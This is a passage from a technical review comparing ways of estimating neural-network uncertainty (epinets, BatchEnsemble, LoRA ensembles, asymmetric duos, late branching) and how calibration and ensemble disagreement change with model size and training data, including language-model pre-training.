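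Quint's own method did slightly better than the ensemble at detection, with scores of 91.55 and 95.09. It makes 50 variants of one trained network by randomly changing one layer and refitting the next so that outputs on familiar data stay nearly the same. Building the variants took at most about 100 seconds, after 8,010 seconds of ordinary training. But running them took about as long as running 50 separate networks, so the method saves compute in training but not in inference.

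Two further studies use CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each image, so a model's probabilities can be compared directly with the share of people who chose each label. Neither study tests on shifted images. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), an epinet and an ensemble of eight had nearly the same error in estimating how much people disagree about an image, at 0.307 and 0.308. The epinet was less accurate, at 90.0% against the ensemble's 93.2%.

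*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whether each method could estimate the error in its own probabilities. It compared predicted with actual squared error on the original task and on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each image.

| | Predicted error, original task | Actual error, original task | Predicted error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
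|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

Both methods underestimated their errors. The ensemble's estimate was closer to the truth on the original task, and the epinet's was closer on the harder one. When the task became harder, the ensemble's members disagreed no more than before, while the epinet's error estimate rose almost sixfold. For a team that needs a warning when a model is performing poorly, the epinet's rising estimate could be more useful than the ensemble's small advantage in accuracy (94.9% against 93.4% on the original task).

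## Ensembles that share most of their weights

An epinet adds a small random network to one base network instead of training a full ensemble. Other methods keep the ensemble but let its members share weights or part of their training, which saves memory and sometimes training compute. Ten separate networks of one billion parameters each require storing ten billion parameters, but only 1.18 billion if they share 98% of their weights.

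The risk is that members with so much in common make the same mistakes. Averaging K independent members divides their variance by K, but if the members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has a variance of

variance of one member × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K).

Averaging four independent members reduces the variance from 4 to 1. If the members have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 3.7, and adding more members can't bring it below 3.6. A shared-weight ensemble is therefore worth running only if its members' predictions still differ.

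### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, build every member from one shared set of weights. Each member has two short lists of its own for each layer, with one multiplier per input and one per output. To get a member's version of a weight, the method multiplies the shared weight by the two multipliers for its input and output:

member's weight = shared weight × input multiplier × output multiplier.

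If a shared weight is 2 and a member's multipliers for it are 1.1 and 0.9, that member uses a weight of 1.98. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,024 multipliers. In ResNet-32, a small image network, four members added 10% to the parameter count, whereas four separate networks would have added 300%.

All members can run in one batch, because the computer can scale each member's inputs, apply the shared weights to all of them at once, and scale the outputs. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks. The speed-up comes from using the hardware more efficiently, since the amount of arithmetic still grows with the number of members.

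In the BatchEnsemble paper's tests, four members achieved much of an ordinary ensemble's gain. On CIFAR-100, a single network reached 78.3% accuracy, BatchEnsemble 80.3% and four separate networks 81.0%. BatchEnsemble trained for 50% more passes than the single network, because each member saw only part of each batch. A dropout ensemble, which runs one network several times with different units randomly switched off, reached only 78.9% with the same extra training, so the extra training probably doesn't explain BatchEnsemble's whole gain.

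Later tests have been less favourable. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds per method and tested them on ordinary images, the most strongly distorted images, and detecting photographs of house numbers. The last three rows of the table show disagreement between members, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

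| | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 94.1% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy, distorted images | 55.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| Calibration error, ordinary images | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Calibration error, distorted images | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| Detection of house numbers | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Disagreement, ordinary images | – | 0.002 | 0.037 |
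| Disagreement, distorted images | – | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| Disagreement, house numbers | – | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble scored close to the single network on every measure, and its members hardly disagreed even on images of house numbers. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, four members of a small network gave almost identical answers on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction.

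The paper also proves that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations open to separate networks. This restriction alone can't explain why its members disagree so little. The dropout ensemble in the same study used a single set of weights, yet its disagreement on distorted images was 0.088, eleven times that of BatchEnsemble. The dropout ensemble was also better calibrated on these images, with an error of 0.251.

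Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for at least three times as long, which may account for their better results. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) came closer to that training length in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, with 200 passes over CIFAR-10 instead of 75. A ten-member BatchEnsemble still did no better than a single network at detecting images very different from the training data, scoring 0.905 against 0.912, while a deep ensemble scored 0.928. On ImageNet, where all the methods started from a pretrained ResNet-50, BatchEnsemble did worse than the single network, scoring 0.761 against 0.779.

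Sharing everything except the last layer worked even less well. Hofman and colleagues trained ten output layers on one shared network and used disagreement among the layers to detect unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 the score was 0.498, no better than guessing.

### Where sharing helps

Shared weights work much better on spreadsheet-like data. In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) tested ensembles of 32 small networks on 46 datasets, half of which had 12,000 training rows or fewer. They trained the members side by side, either with separate weights or with BatchEnsemble's sharing, and tuned the settings for each version. The shared-weight version performed better on average. They conclude that sharing acts as a strong regulariser, which limits overfitting. The individual members were weak and overfitted, but their averaged predictions were accurate.

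The multipliers at the first layer mattered most. Removing them made the results worse, while removing all the others instead made the results slightly better. Gorishniy and colleagues start these multipliers at random values of +1 or −1, so each member receives the input columns with a different pattern of signs. Hofman and colleagues drew their starting multipliers from a distribution centred on 1, which makes the members more alike at the start. The different starting values might partly explain why these results differ from the image results, but neither study tests this across both kinds of data.

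The amount of training data may also affect how much members disagree. Wen and colleagues found that when data were scarce, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about as much as separate networks. They suggest that weights stay close to their starting values in this case, so members that start out different remain different.

### Splitting partway through training

Members can also share part of their training instead of their final weights. In late branching, a team trains one network for a while, copies it, and then trains each copy on the remaining data in a different order. This reduces training compute but not the memory or arithmetic needed to run the ensemble.

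Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this loses. They trained small language models, with 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, to predict text one byte at a time. They split each model in two after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% or 62.5% of its training and compared each pair with two networks trained separately from the start. They measured disagreement as the average member's log-loss minus the log-loss of an ensemble that averages its members' log-probabilities, so less disagreement means less benefit from averaging.

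If f is the shared fraction of training, the fitted law is

share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × f^0.445.

The exponent is close to ½, so disagreement falls steeply at first. Sharing an eighth of training removes about 34% of it, and sharing half removes about 63%. The figure for half comes from the curve, because the researchers did not split any network at that point. The formula also fails near the end of training. Copies that share all of their training (f = 1) are identical and cannot disagree, but the formula gives a reduction of only 86%.

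For a pair of networks, sharing half of the training saves a quarter of the total training compute. For the largest model, with 170 million parameters, two separate copies lowered log-loss by 0.0118 per byte. By the fitted law, a pair that splits halfway through training keeps 37% of that reduction, or 0.0044. The last row of the table uses the researchers' fitted curve for single networks, with parameters and data increased together.

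| | Training compute | Reduction in log-loss | Inference FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | – | 1 |
| Pair that splits halfway | 1.5 | 0.0044 | 2 |
| Two separate networks | 2 | 0.0118 | 2 |
| One larger network | 1.5 | about 0.012 | 1.2 |

Compared with a single network, the branched pair needs half the extra training compute of two separate networks but provides only 37% of their gain. For the same training compute, the larger network lowers the loss more than twice as much as the branched pair, and it needs less arithmetic to run. These figures are approximate, partly because the curve for single networks comes from models trained on half as much text per parameter. The law may also underestimate how much disagreement a model of this size keeps. After sharing 62.5% of training, the largest model kept 38% of its disagreement, while the law predicts 30%. But a pair that split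 halfway would have to keep nearly all of its disagreement to match the larger network.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to restore the lost disagreement by rewarding one copy for differing from the other. Disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the members' average loss also increased, which cancelled between 93% and 106% of the added benefit of averaging.

### LoRA ensembles

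Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large pretrained network with little memory. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction, so the layer uses

W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% of the original 589,824. In a LoRA ensemble, each member has its own corrections and all members share W₀.

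Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their language models after 62.5% of training and trained two sets of low-rank corrections (LoRA) for each on the remaining data. The two resulting models disagreed only 9–18% as much as separately trained networks, compared with 25–38% for pairs that split at the same point and kept training all their weights. The LoRA pairs' averaged predictions had a higher log-loss than one ordinary network trained to the end. The researchers tuned the learning rate only at a small model size and used a different optimiser set-up for the corrections, so the low rank may not be the only cause of the LoRA pairs' weaker results.

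In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) report much better results on image classification. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, either in full or with LoRA, and compared single networks with ensembles of 16.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.18 | 0.764 |
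| One network, LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.67 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble of 16, full fine-tuning | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.75 | 0.748 |
| Ensemble of 16, LoRA | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.899 |

Much of the LoRA ensemble's advantage comes from LoRA itself. A single LoRA network was almost as accurate as 16 fully fine-tuned ones and better on the other three measures. Ensembling added 2.9 points of accuracy to LoRA and 3.2 to full fine-tuning. It made LoRA's calibration slightly worse, because the members were already underconfident, but temperature scaling corrected this.

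The gains from ensembling varied by task. On photographs of skin lesions, ensembling raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.8 points, from 83.2% to 88.0%, but raised full fine-tuning's by only 1.7. The researchers did not group these photographs by patient or lesion before splitting them, so near-duplicates may appear in both the training and the test data. On a large set of plant and animal photographs, four LoRA members gained 1.6 points over one, while four fully fine-tuned members gained 7.0. The fully fine-tuned ensemble was slightly more accurate there, at 49.6% against 49.3% for LoRA. BatchEnsemble did worse than a single network on both tasks the researchers tried it on, with 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

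The two studies use different baselines. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare LoRA pairs with networks that were each trained from their own random starting weights. In the study by Mühlematter and colleagues, the fully fine-tuned members all start from the same pretrained network, so they lack much of the disagreement that separate training would provide. A LoRA ensemble can do well against that baseline and still disagree far less than separately pretrained networks.

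The baselines do not fully explain the difference between the two results. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared LoRA with full training from a shared checkpoint, and found that members disagreed less with LoRA, whereas Mühlematter and colleagues found that they disagreed more on the skin lesion data. In Mühlematter and colleagues' networks, LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices, and these were almost unrelated from one member to the next, while fully fine-tuned members stayed close to the pretrained weights. Their networks were also learning a new task, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language models continued their original training.

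Training settings also affect how much the members of a LoRA ensemble disagree. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of agricultural images, LoRA members disagreed less than fully fine-tuned ones when the learning rate was constant. A learning-rate schedule increased disagreement among the LoRA members and reduced it among the fully fine-tuned ones, and data augmentation brought LoRA close to full fine-tuning. *POETS* (2026) found that disagreement in an ensemble of language models increased when the rank was raised from 16 to 256, and also when each member was given different random weights on the training examples. A team relying on a LoRA ensemble's disagreement should therefore measure it under its own settings.

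On CIFAR-100, a 16-member LoRA ensemble used about a fourteenth of the parameters and a ninth of the memory of 16 full networks, and it ran more than five times as fast on single images. Training took about as long for both, and each LoRA member still needs its own pass through the network. A fair comparison in FLOPs would therefore be with a single LoRA network that uses about 16 times the compute of one member. The CIFAR-100 comparison includes only one size of network, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble or the larger network would do better.

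### A small separate partner

Zhou and colleagues' Asymmetric Duos pair a large network with a much smaller one that was pretrained separately. The two networks share no weights, yet the small one adds only about 10–20% to the FLOPs. The pair's raw scores are a weighted sum of the two networks' raw scores. When the small network was very small, the large network's scores counted up to seven times as much.

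For example, suppose the large network has a weight of 0.9 and the small one 0.2, and the large network scores "cat" 2 and "dog" 1. By itself, the large network gives "cat" a probability of 73%. If the small network scores "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 2, the combined scores are 1.9 and 1.3, and the probability falls to 65%. If the small network instead scores "cat" 2 and "dog" 0.5, the probability rises to 77%. The answer is "cat" in both cases, but its probability is lower when the networks disagree.

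Zhou and colleagues tested four large networks with many small partners on five image test sets, two of which had shifted data. The gains depended on the measure:

| Measure | Effect of adding the small network |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Consistent gain once the small network adds at least 10% to the compute |
| Calibration error | Little change, because temperature scaling had already corrected most of it |
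| Ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones | Gain in almost all cases, even with very small partners |
| Error rate averaged over different levels of abstention | Substantial gain with as little as 10% more compute |
| Share of images the model can answer at 98% accuracy | Gain at all levels of added compute |

Most of the benefit for uncertainty remained when the researchers kept the large network's answers and used the pair only to set the confidence. The answers are then the same with and without the partner, so both confidence scores are evaluated on the same mistakes. This avoids the problem that Ashukha and colleagues identified with comparing how well different models detect their own mistakes.

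The small network also helped when the large one was a model soup, a single network made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. A soup takes no more compute to run than one of those versions, so combining the two methods adds only the compute needed to run the small network.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a single network 10–20% larger would improve the ranking of mistakes as much, so it is still unknown whether adding the partner is better than adding size on that measure.

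## How a single model's own uncertainty changes with size

The probability a classifier gives to its chosen class can serve as an uncertainty estimate. If that estimate improves as networks grow, a larger network provides some of the benefit of an uncertainty method without adding one. Researchers have looked for this trend by surveying hundreds of trained networks, but these differ in design, training data and training method as well as in size.

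### Overconfidence in older networks

In 2017, larger models seemed to be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues trained ResNets of different depths and widths on CIFAR-100 and found that the larger ones made fewer mistakes but had a much higher calibration error. They suggest this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability assigned to the correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the log-loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. A larger network can increase its confidence further, and the extra confidence is misplaced on test images it gets wrong.

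Weak regularisation also worsened calibration. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so a team that tunes only for accuracy can end up with an overconfident network.

Temperature scaling removed most of the problem:

| | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet with 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet with 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
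| ResNet with 152 layers, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |

On CIFAR-100, the large network has more than three times the small one's calibration error before correction, but less after it. Guo and colleagues also tried tuning a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers were nearly equal. Most of the measured error was therefore general overconfidence, which a computer can correct in a fraction of a second. These results don't show how size affects the remaining error or what happens on shifted data.

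### Newer designs and distorted images

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including vision transformers and BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large datasets. Several of the newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The researchers also rescaled every network's outputs with a temperature tuned on a fifth of the ImageNet test images, so that general over- or underconfidence would not hide other differences.

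On ordinary images, larger networks in most families had slightly higher calibration error after temperature scaling. Under the strongest ImageNet-C distortions, larger networks in most families were better calibrated. Larger networks also lost accuracy more slowly as the distortions grew. Greater size therefore improved calibration most on shifted data, where temperature scaling is least reliable.

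The small disadvantage on ordinary images is uncertain because it depends on how researchers estimate calibration error. A perfectly calibrated network that makes ten predictions at 80% confidence will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, so the measured gap between confidence and accuracy is usually above zero. This bias grows with the number of bins, because each bin holds fewer predictions, and it tends to be larger for less accurate networks. Among the BiT networks, Minderer and colleagues could make accurate networks look either better or worse calibrated than inaccurate ones by changing the number of bins.

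They also tested whether the difference would matter to someone using the networks. One large BiT network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than a small one's, but a calibration error 0.009 higher. The researchers supposed that a system could decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, when its confidence was low. The larger network had the lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of inputs. The more accurate network also did better in the other families they tested.

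### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A well-calibrated network's confidence may still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an example with two models that predict stock prices. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. The second is right only 40% of the time, but reports 60% confidence when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. An investor who followed the second model only when it reported 60% would never make a mistake. Yet its calibration error is 0.40, while the first model's is zero.

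The survey by Galil and colleagues covers 523 released ImageNet classifiers. Besides calibration, it measures ranking, which is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. Across all the networks, calibration error had almost no correlation with either size or accuracy. Within families the correlations were strong, but their signs differed between families. Larger networks in the DLA family had worse calibration and better ranking, while in the XCiT family the reverse was true. A team that moves to a larger network in the same family may therefore improve calibration but worsen ranking, or vice versa.

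As Ashukha and colleagues pointed out, comparing ranking across networks is imperfect because each network makes different mistakes. Galil and colleagues argue that ranking is less affected by differences in accuracy than most alternative measures. They also report a more direct measure, the share of images a network can answer at a required accuracy. The best vision transformer could answer 47% of ImageNet images at 99% accuracy, or 80% at 95%. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach either accuracy, however many images it declined. It was still more accurate over the full test set than another vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, which exceeded 95% accuracy on the half of the images it was most confident about.

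The training method often mattered more than size. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same design, trained with and without distillation, and found that distillation improved ranking in almost every pair. It also improved calibration more than any other training method they compared. Students often had better uncertainty estimates than their teachers. In one set of experiments, engineers removed parts of a network and trained the rest to imitate the original, and the smaller networks gave better uncertainty estimates than the original.

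Temperature scaling usually improved ranking too. It never changes the order of the classes for one image, but it can change which of two images gets the higher confidence:

| | Raw scores for three classes | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3, 2, −5 | 73% | 62% |
| Image B | 3, 1, 1 | 79% | 58% |

Image A has one other class scoring close to the top class, and image B has two that score further below it. Raising the temperature gives lower-scoring classes more weight, so the top class's probability falls further for B. In the survey, the networks whose ranking improved tended to have a tuned temperature below 1, while ranking more often got worse in networks with a tuned temperature above 1.

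Galil and colleagues ran dropout ensembles with 30 passes per image and used the entropy of the average prediction as the uncertainty score. This score consistently ranked predictions less accurately than the network's own confidence did, despite using 30 times the inference compute. The method performed well in their companion study of images from unknown classes, so this result applies to finding mistakes on familiar classes.

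### How much comes from training data

Large pretrained networks, such as the one trained on Instagram photographs, did far better on ImageNet-A than the ResNets in the epinet study. But they differed from those ResNets in both design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

ImageNet-A accuracies are also hard to compare with ordinary ones. The photographs cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. Minderer and colleagues follow the common practice of ignoring a network's scores for the other 800, so the network can't predict any of them.

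The BiT networks allow a cleaner test of data, because the same designs come in versions pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data consistently raised accuracy on ordinary images, especially for the larger networks. Calibration error after temperature scaling showed no such trend:

| | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
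| BiT with 50 layers, standard width | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
| BiT with 101 layers, three times as wide | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

These versions also trained for different lengths of time. When Minderer and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed, the amount of data still had no significant effect on calibration. Longer training on the same data made networks more accurate but worse calibrated.

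On shifted images, including ImageNet-A, more accurate networks were usually better calibrated. Extra data may therefore improve calibration under shift by improving accuracy, even though it has little effect on ordinary images.

ImageNet-O instead tests whether a network is less confident about images from unknown classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives "photosphere" and "verdigris" as examples. In their companion study, Galil and colleagues also tested networks on images from unknown classes, and found that vision transformers and CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text, did well. Distillation helped there too, so size was again only one of several influences.

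*Plex* (2022) was a deliberate attempt to get reliable uncertainty from large-scale pretraining. Its largest image network, Plex L, is a modified vision transformer that trained on 4 billion images. Galil and colleagues compare the Plex networks' ranking scores, given here as percentages, with that of the best ordinary vision transformer in their survey:

| | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Plex S, the smallest | 86.7 |
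| Plex M | 87.4 |
| Plex L, the largest | 87.7 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 88.5 |

Within the Plex family, the score rises by one point from the smallest network to the largest. But ViT-L/16-384 scored higher than Plex L with fewer parameters and about one three-hundredth as many pretraining images. In total, 18 ordinary vision transformers scored higher than Plex L, including two with only 36 million and 22 million parameters. ViT-B/32-SAM was not pretrained, and belongs to a group of networks that also ranked their answers very well.

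Plex had other aims as well, so one ImageNet score doesn't fully evaluate it. Still, neither size nor data explains why some vision transformers estimate uncertainty so well, since others with similar designs and amounts of data had much weaker estimates. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings of the two groups and found no clear explanation. A team choosing among released networks should measure the quality of their uncertainty estimates directly, because the largest network may not have the best ones.

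### Calibration of language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the calibration of 45 released language models by trying to improve their next-token probabilities. They adjusted the probability of each model's most likely token using two tuned constants, then rescaled the other probabilities so that the total stayed at 1. They tuned the constants on half of their texts and measured the log-loss on the other half. This correction should noticeably lower the loss of a badly calibrated model.

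The gains were tiny at every size:

| Family | Smallest model | Loss removed | Largest model | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million parameters | 0.018% | 12 billion | 0.044% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 web text | 7 million | 0.003% | 1.3 billion | 0.007% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.022% | 72 billion | 0.001% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.014% | 9.7 billion | −0.003% |

The negative figure means the correction made the largest Delphi model slightly worse. The direction of the trend depends on the model family, as it does for image classifiers, but here all the differences are very small. Corrections that could change the whole distribution also removed less than 0.34% of the loss. This test can miss errors that the chosen corrections can't fix, so it doesn't prove that the models are almost perfectly calibrated.

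In the researchers' own character models, which are small and predict text byte by byte, a flexible correction removed about 0.6–0.7% of the avoidable loss at the smallest size and less than 0.1% at the largest. The larger models were also trained on more text, so size may not explain the whole difference.

These results apply to predicting the next token of ordinary text. Developers then usually post-train a model to be an assistant that follows instructions. This changes its probabilities for purposes other than matching the frequencies of ordinary text, so the calibration measured beforehand may not last. Calibration on single tokens also differs from calibration on whole answers, because a right or wrong answer can be worded in many ways. A team that relies on an assistant's stated confidence has to test that confidence on the team's own questions.

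### Predicting where a language model is wrong

Good calibration does not reveal where a language model is wrong. Part of its log-loss comes from randomness that no model could predict, such as which name a writer will choose for a character. The rest is reducible loss, which a better model could avoid. The usual measure of a single model's uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, but entropy does not separate these two parts. For example, if a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, its reducible loss is zero when the true chances are also 50% each and 0.37 when they are 90% and 10%. Its entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

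Disagreement between models could work better, because two good models should agree about randomness that neither can predict. For two models with probabilities q₁ and q₂, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure disagreement at one point in a text as

−2 log Σ √(q₁(y) q₂(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. If both models give two tokens 50% each, the disagreement is zero. If one model gives them 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, it is 1.02.

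To test which score predicts reducible loss better, researchers need the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a larger model, called the reference, in their place. Their test on the Qwen models had four steps:

1. They paired models of similar size from two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The largest pair had 14 billion parameters in each model. The reference was Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion.
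2. At selected points in recent web texts, they estimated each model's reducible loss as Σ r(y) log(r(y)/q(y)), where r is the reference's probability and q the model's. They averaged the result over the pair.
3. For each score, they fitted a straight line that predicts this estimate, using 1,536 points in the texts.
4. They measured how much of the variation each line explained at 1,280 points in other texts.

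They also trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict the same quantity. For the other families, they used three copies of each model and a different reference. The table shows the share of variance explained at the largest size tested. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative scores are worse.

| Family | Size of each model | Disagreement | Entropy of one model | Linear probe |
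|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 598 million | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |

Disagreement did best in all four families. In the small character models (about 1 million to 51 million parameters), entropy did better than disagreement at every size. One possible reason is that small models fail to learn much that a larger model could. Copies of the same small model share these gaps, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that an ensemble cannot detect errors its members share.

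The main weakness of this test is its use of Qwen2.5-72B as the reference for measuring error. The test misses any error the reference shares with the smaller models, and it probably shares some with the smaller Qwen2.5 model. Pairing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 may also inflate the advantage of disagreement over entropy. Where the two generations differ, the pair disagrees more and the Qwen3 model tends to be further from the reference, so the disagreement score and the measured error both rise even if Qwen3 is right. Among the Delphi copies, which differ only in their random seeds, disagreement still explained about three times as much as entropy. This suggests that the advantage is real but that the Qwen figure may overstate it.

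The probe may have done poorly partly because it was trained on only 1,152 points from the texts, with another 384 reserved for choosing its settings. A probe trained on more text might do better, and using it would require only one model.

The comparison also does not control for compute. Measuring disagreement requires running two or three models, while entropy needs only one. The compute used to run two 14-billion-parameter models could instead run one 28-billion-parameter model, which should make fewer errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test how well the larger model's entropy would predict its remaining errors. Their result supports running a second model to find where a team's current model is weak, but not as a general way to reduce mistakes.

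### Disagreement as networks grow

In a Bayesian view, a larger network should be more uncertain than a smaller one given the same data, because more versions of it fit that data. Among small networks, uncertainty often falls with size instead. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that uncertainty collapsed as simple fully connected networks grew, for reasons its authors could not identify. A modified ensemble training method restored the expected increase without making predictions worse.

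Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced the collapse with ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, accuracy stayed about the same and disagreement fell, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing. But detection of the clothing images improved slightly. Detection depends only on whether disagreement is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and that order can hold even when disagreement falls on both. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found a significant decline in detection when they trained similar ensembles on CIFAR-10, so widening the networks does not always preserve the order.

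Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles. To show the effect, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged each group. The averages of larger groups disagreed less, and their disagreement was slightly worse at detecting photographs of house numbers.

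As a more direct test, Kirsch extracted ten overlapping parts from one wide digit network, choosing parts that differed as much as possible but still classified the training digits well. These parts disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, but their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing images than the original network's entropy. The experiment shows that a wide network contains parts that can disagree, but it doesn't show that averaging over them causes the collapse. Dern and colleagues' theory already predicts that disagreement shrinks with width in random-feature models.

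Disagreement does not fall with size in every network. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured it on CIFAR-10 using methods that produce varying predictions from a single trained network:

| Networks | Source of variation | Disagreement as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Random units switched off | Falls slowly |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | Random units switched off | Roughly flat |
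| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | Weights drawn from a learned distribution | Rises |

For the vision transformers, disagreement was proportional to the parameter count raised to a power between 0 and −0.2, so doubling the size lowered it by less than 13%. Rosso and colleagues call the ResNet experiment preliminary, and none of the three tests used separately trained networks. Separately trained copies of a language model also disagree less as model size increases, but only slowly.

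In experiments by Rosso and colleagues, disagreement usually fell with more training data, as a measure of missing knowledge should. But it rose with more data when they trained ResNets with an optimiser that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights. Disagreement therefore depends on the training method as well as on how much the network has learned.

A system that acts on a fixed level of disagreement may need a new threshold when its models get larger. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever its ensemble's disagreement exceeds 0.2. If larger members halve the disagreement on every scan, only scans that used to score above 0.4 will reach a doctor, even though the scans are still ranked in the same order. The hospital would need to set a new threshold using scans with known diagnoses.

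## Language models: ensembles against larger models in pre-training

As language models grow, the predictions of separately trained copies differ less, so averaging them lowers the loss by less. Enlarging a single model also brings smaller gains the larger it already is. If the gain from enlarging shrinks faster than the gain from averaging, ensembles become a better use of compute as models grow.

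Researchers have compared ensembles with larger models in pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. They score the models by log-loss on held-out text. The result depends heavily on whether they have fresh text to train on or have to reuse the same text many times.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

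The compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The researchers therefore fixed the training text at 200 million tokens, far less than developers normally use, and looked for the lowest loss achievable with any amount of compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, making several passes over the same text.

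At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the models overfitted. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75 per token. The researchers then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes through the text separately for each size. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, and with these settings a larger model was always better. The losses followed the curve

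loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. If the curve holds, no single model trained this way can get below 3.43, however large it is.

Each ensemble averaged the raw scores of K separately trained 300-million-parameter models. As K increased, the loss approached a limit of 3.34, and its distance from that limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K. Three models were enough to bring the loss below 3.43.

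These members used the settings that work best for a single model. Doubling the number of passes and halving the weight decay raised each member's loss from 3.57 to 3.71 but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Members trained this way overfit more, but in different ways, so averaging removes much of the resulting error. If the distance from the limit shrinks exactly as 1/K, where K is the number of members, the losses of the two kinds of ensemble are 3.34 + 0.23/K and 3.27 + 0.44/K, so the overfitted members give a lower loss only when there are more than three.

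| What grows without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter members, tuned as single models | 3.34 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter members, tuned for ensembling | 3.27 |
| Both the number and the size of members | 3.17 |

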